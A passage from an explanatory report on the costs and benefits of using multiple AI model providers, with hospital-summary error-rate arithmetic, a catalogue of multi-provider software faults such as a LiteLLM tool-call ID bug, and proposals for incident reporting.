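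Pandey and Singh (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *Failure Atlas*, a catalogue of faults in software that connects to several AI providers. They wanted a category for models whose behaviour had got worse, but left it empty because none of the many complaints they found met their standard of evidence.

Trout and colleagues suggest an anonymous reporting system, like the one NASA runs for aviation, in which people can describe near misses without embarrassing their employers. The 1998 law that protected companies' Y2K statements had a similar purpose. Trout and colleagues doubt that voluntary reports will be enough and want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents. The EU's AI Act already requires some such reports, but much of the information will go only to the authorities. A report would help the hospital if the airline's engineers had filed it and the hospital's supplier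 could read it.

### What variety costs

Using several models creates new ways to fail. In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh describe a fault in LiteLLM that appeared when a model made two tool calls at once, for example to open two files. LiteLLM gave both calls the same number, so the receiving program joined them into one garbled instruction. Monitoring showed no error, and the problem surfaced only at the next step of the conversation.

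Another fault was in Pandey and Singh's own test software. It worked almost perfectly with five conversations running at once, but with 100 it mixed them up and sent the backup model pieces of other conversations, and the share of correct answers fell to about 28%. In a real hospital, this could put one patient's details into another patient's summary. A second provider also means a second company holding patient records and a second set of passwords to protect.

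The second model may also be worse. Suppose a hospital's main model gets 5% of summaries wrong and the next best gets 8% wrong. If the hospital splits its work equally between them, its error rate rises to 6.5%. If the main model is down 5% of the time and the hospital uses the second only then, the rate is 5.15%. Keeping a backup for outages therefore raises the error rate only slightly, provided staff test the backup often enough to know it works.

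Protecting against silent faults leads to more everyday mistakes, because the less accurate second model has to be in use before anyone knows that the first has a problem. Suppose ten hospitals each produce 1,000 summaries a day. If five of them switch from the model with a 5% error rate to the one with an 8% rate, they make 150 more mistakes a day, or about 55,000 a year. If a bad update to the better model once a year causes mistakes in an extra 1% of its summaries for three weeks, that adds 2,100 mistakes when all ten hospitals use that model and 1,050 when only five do.

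In this example, using two models prevents 1,050 mistakes a year but causes about 55,000. It would reduce the total only if the second model's error rate were within about 0.06 percentage points of the first's. The calculation counts every mistake as equally bad, but a region may reasonably accept more scattered errors to avoid a rare fault that harms patients in every hospital at once. Comparing results from the five hospitals on the other model with those from the rest might also help reveal the fault.
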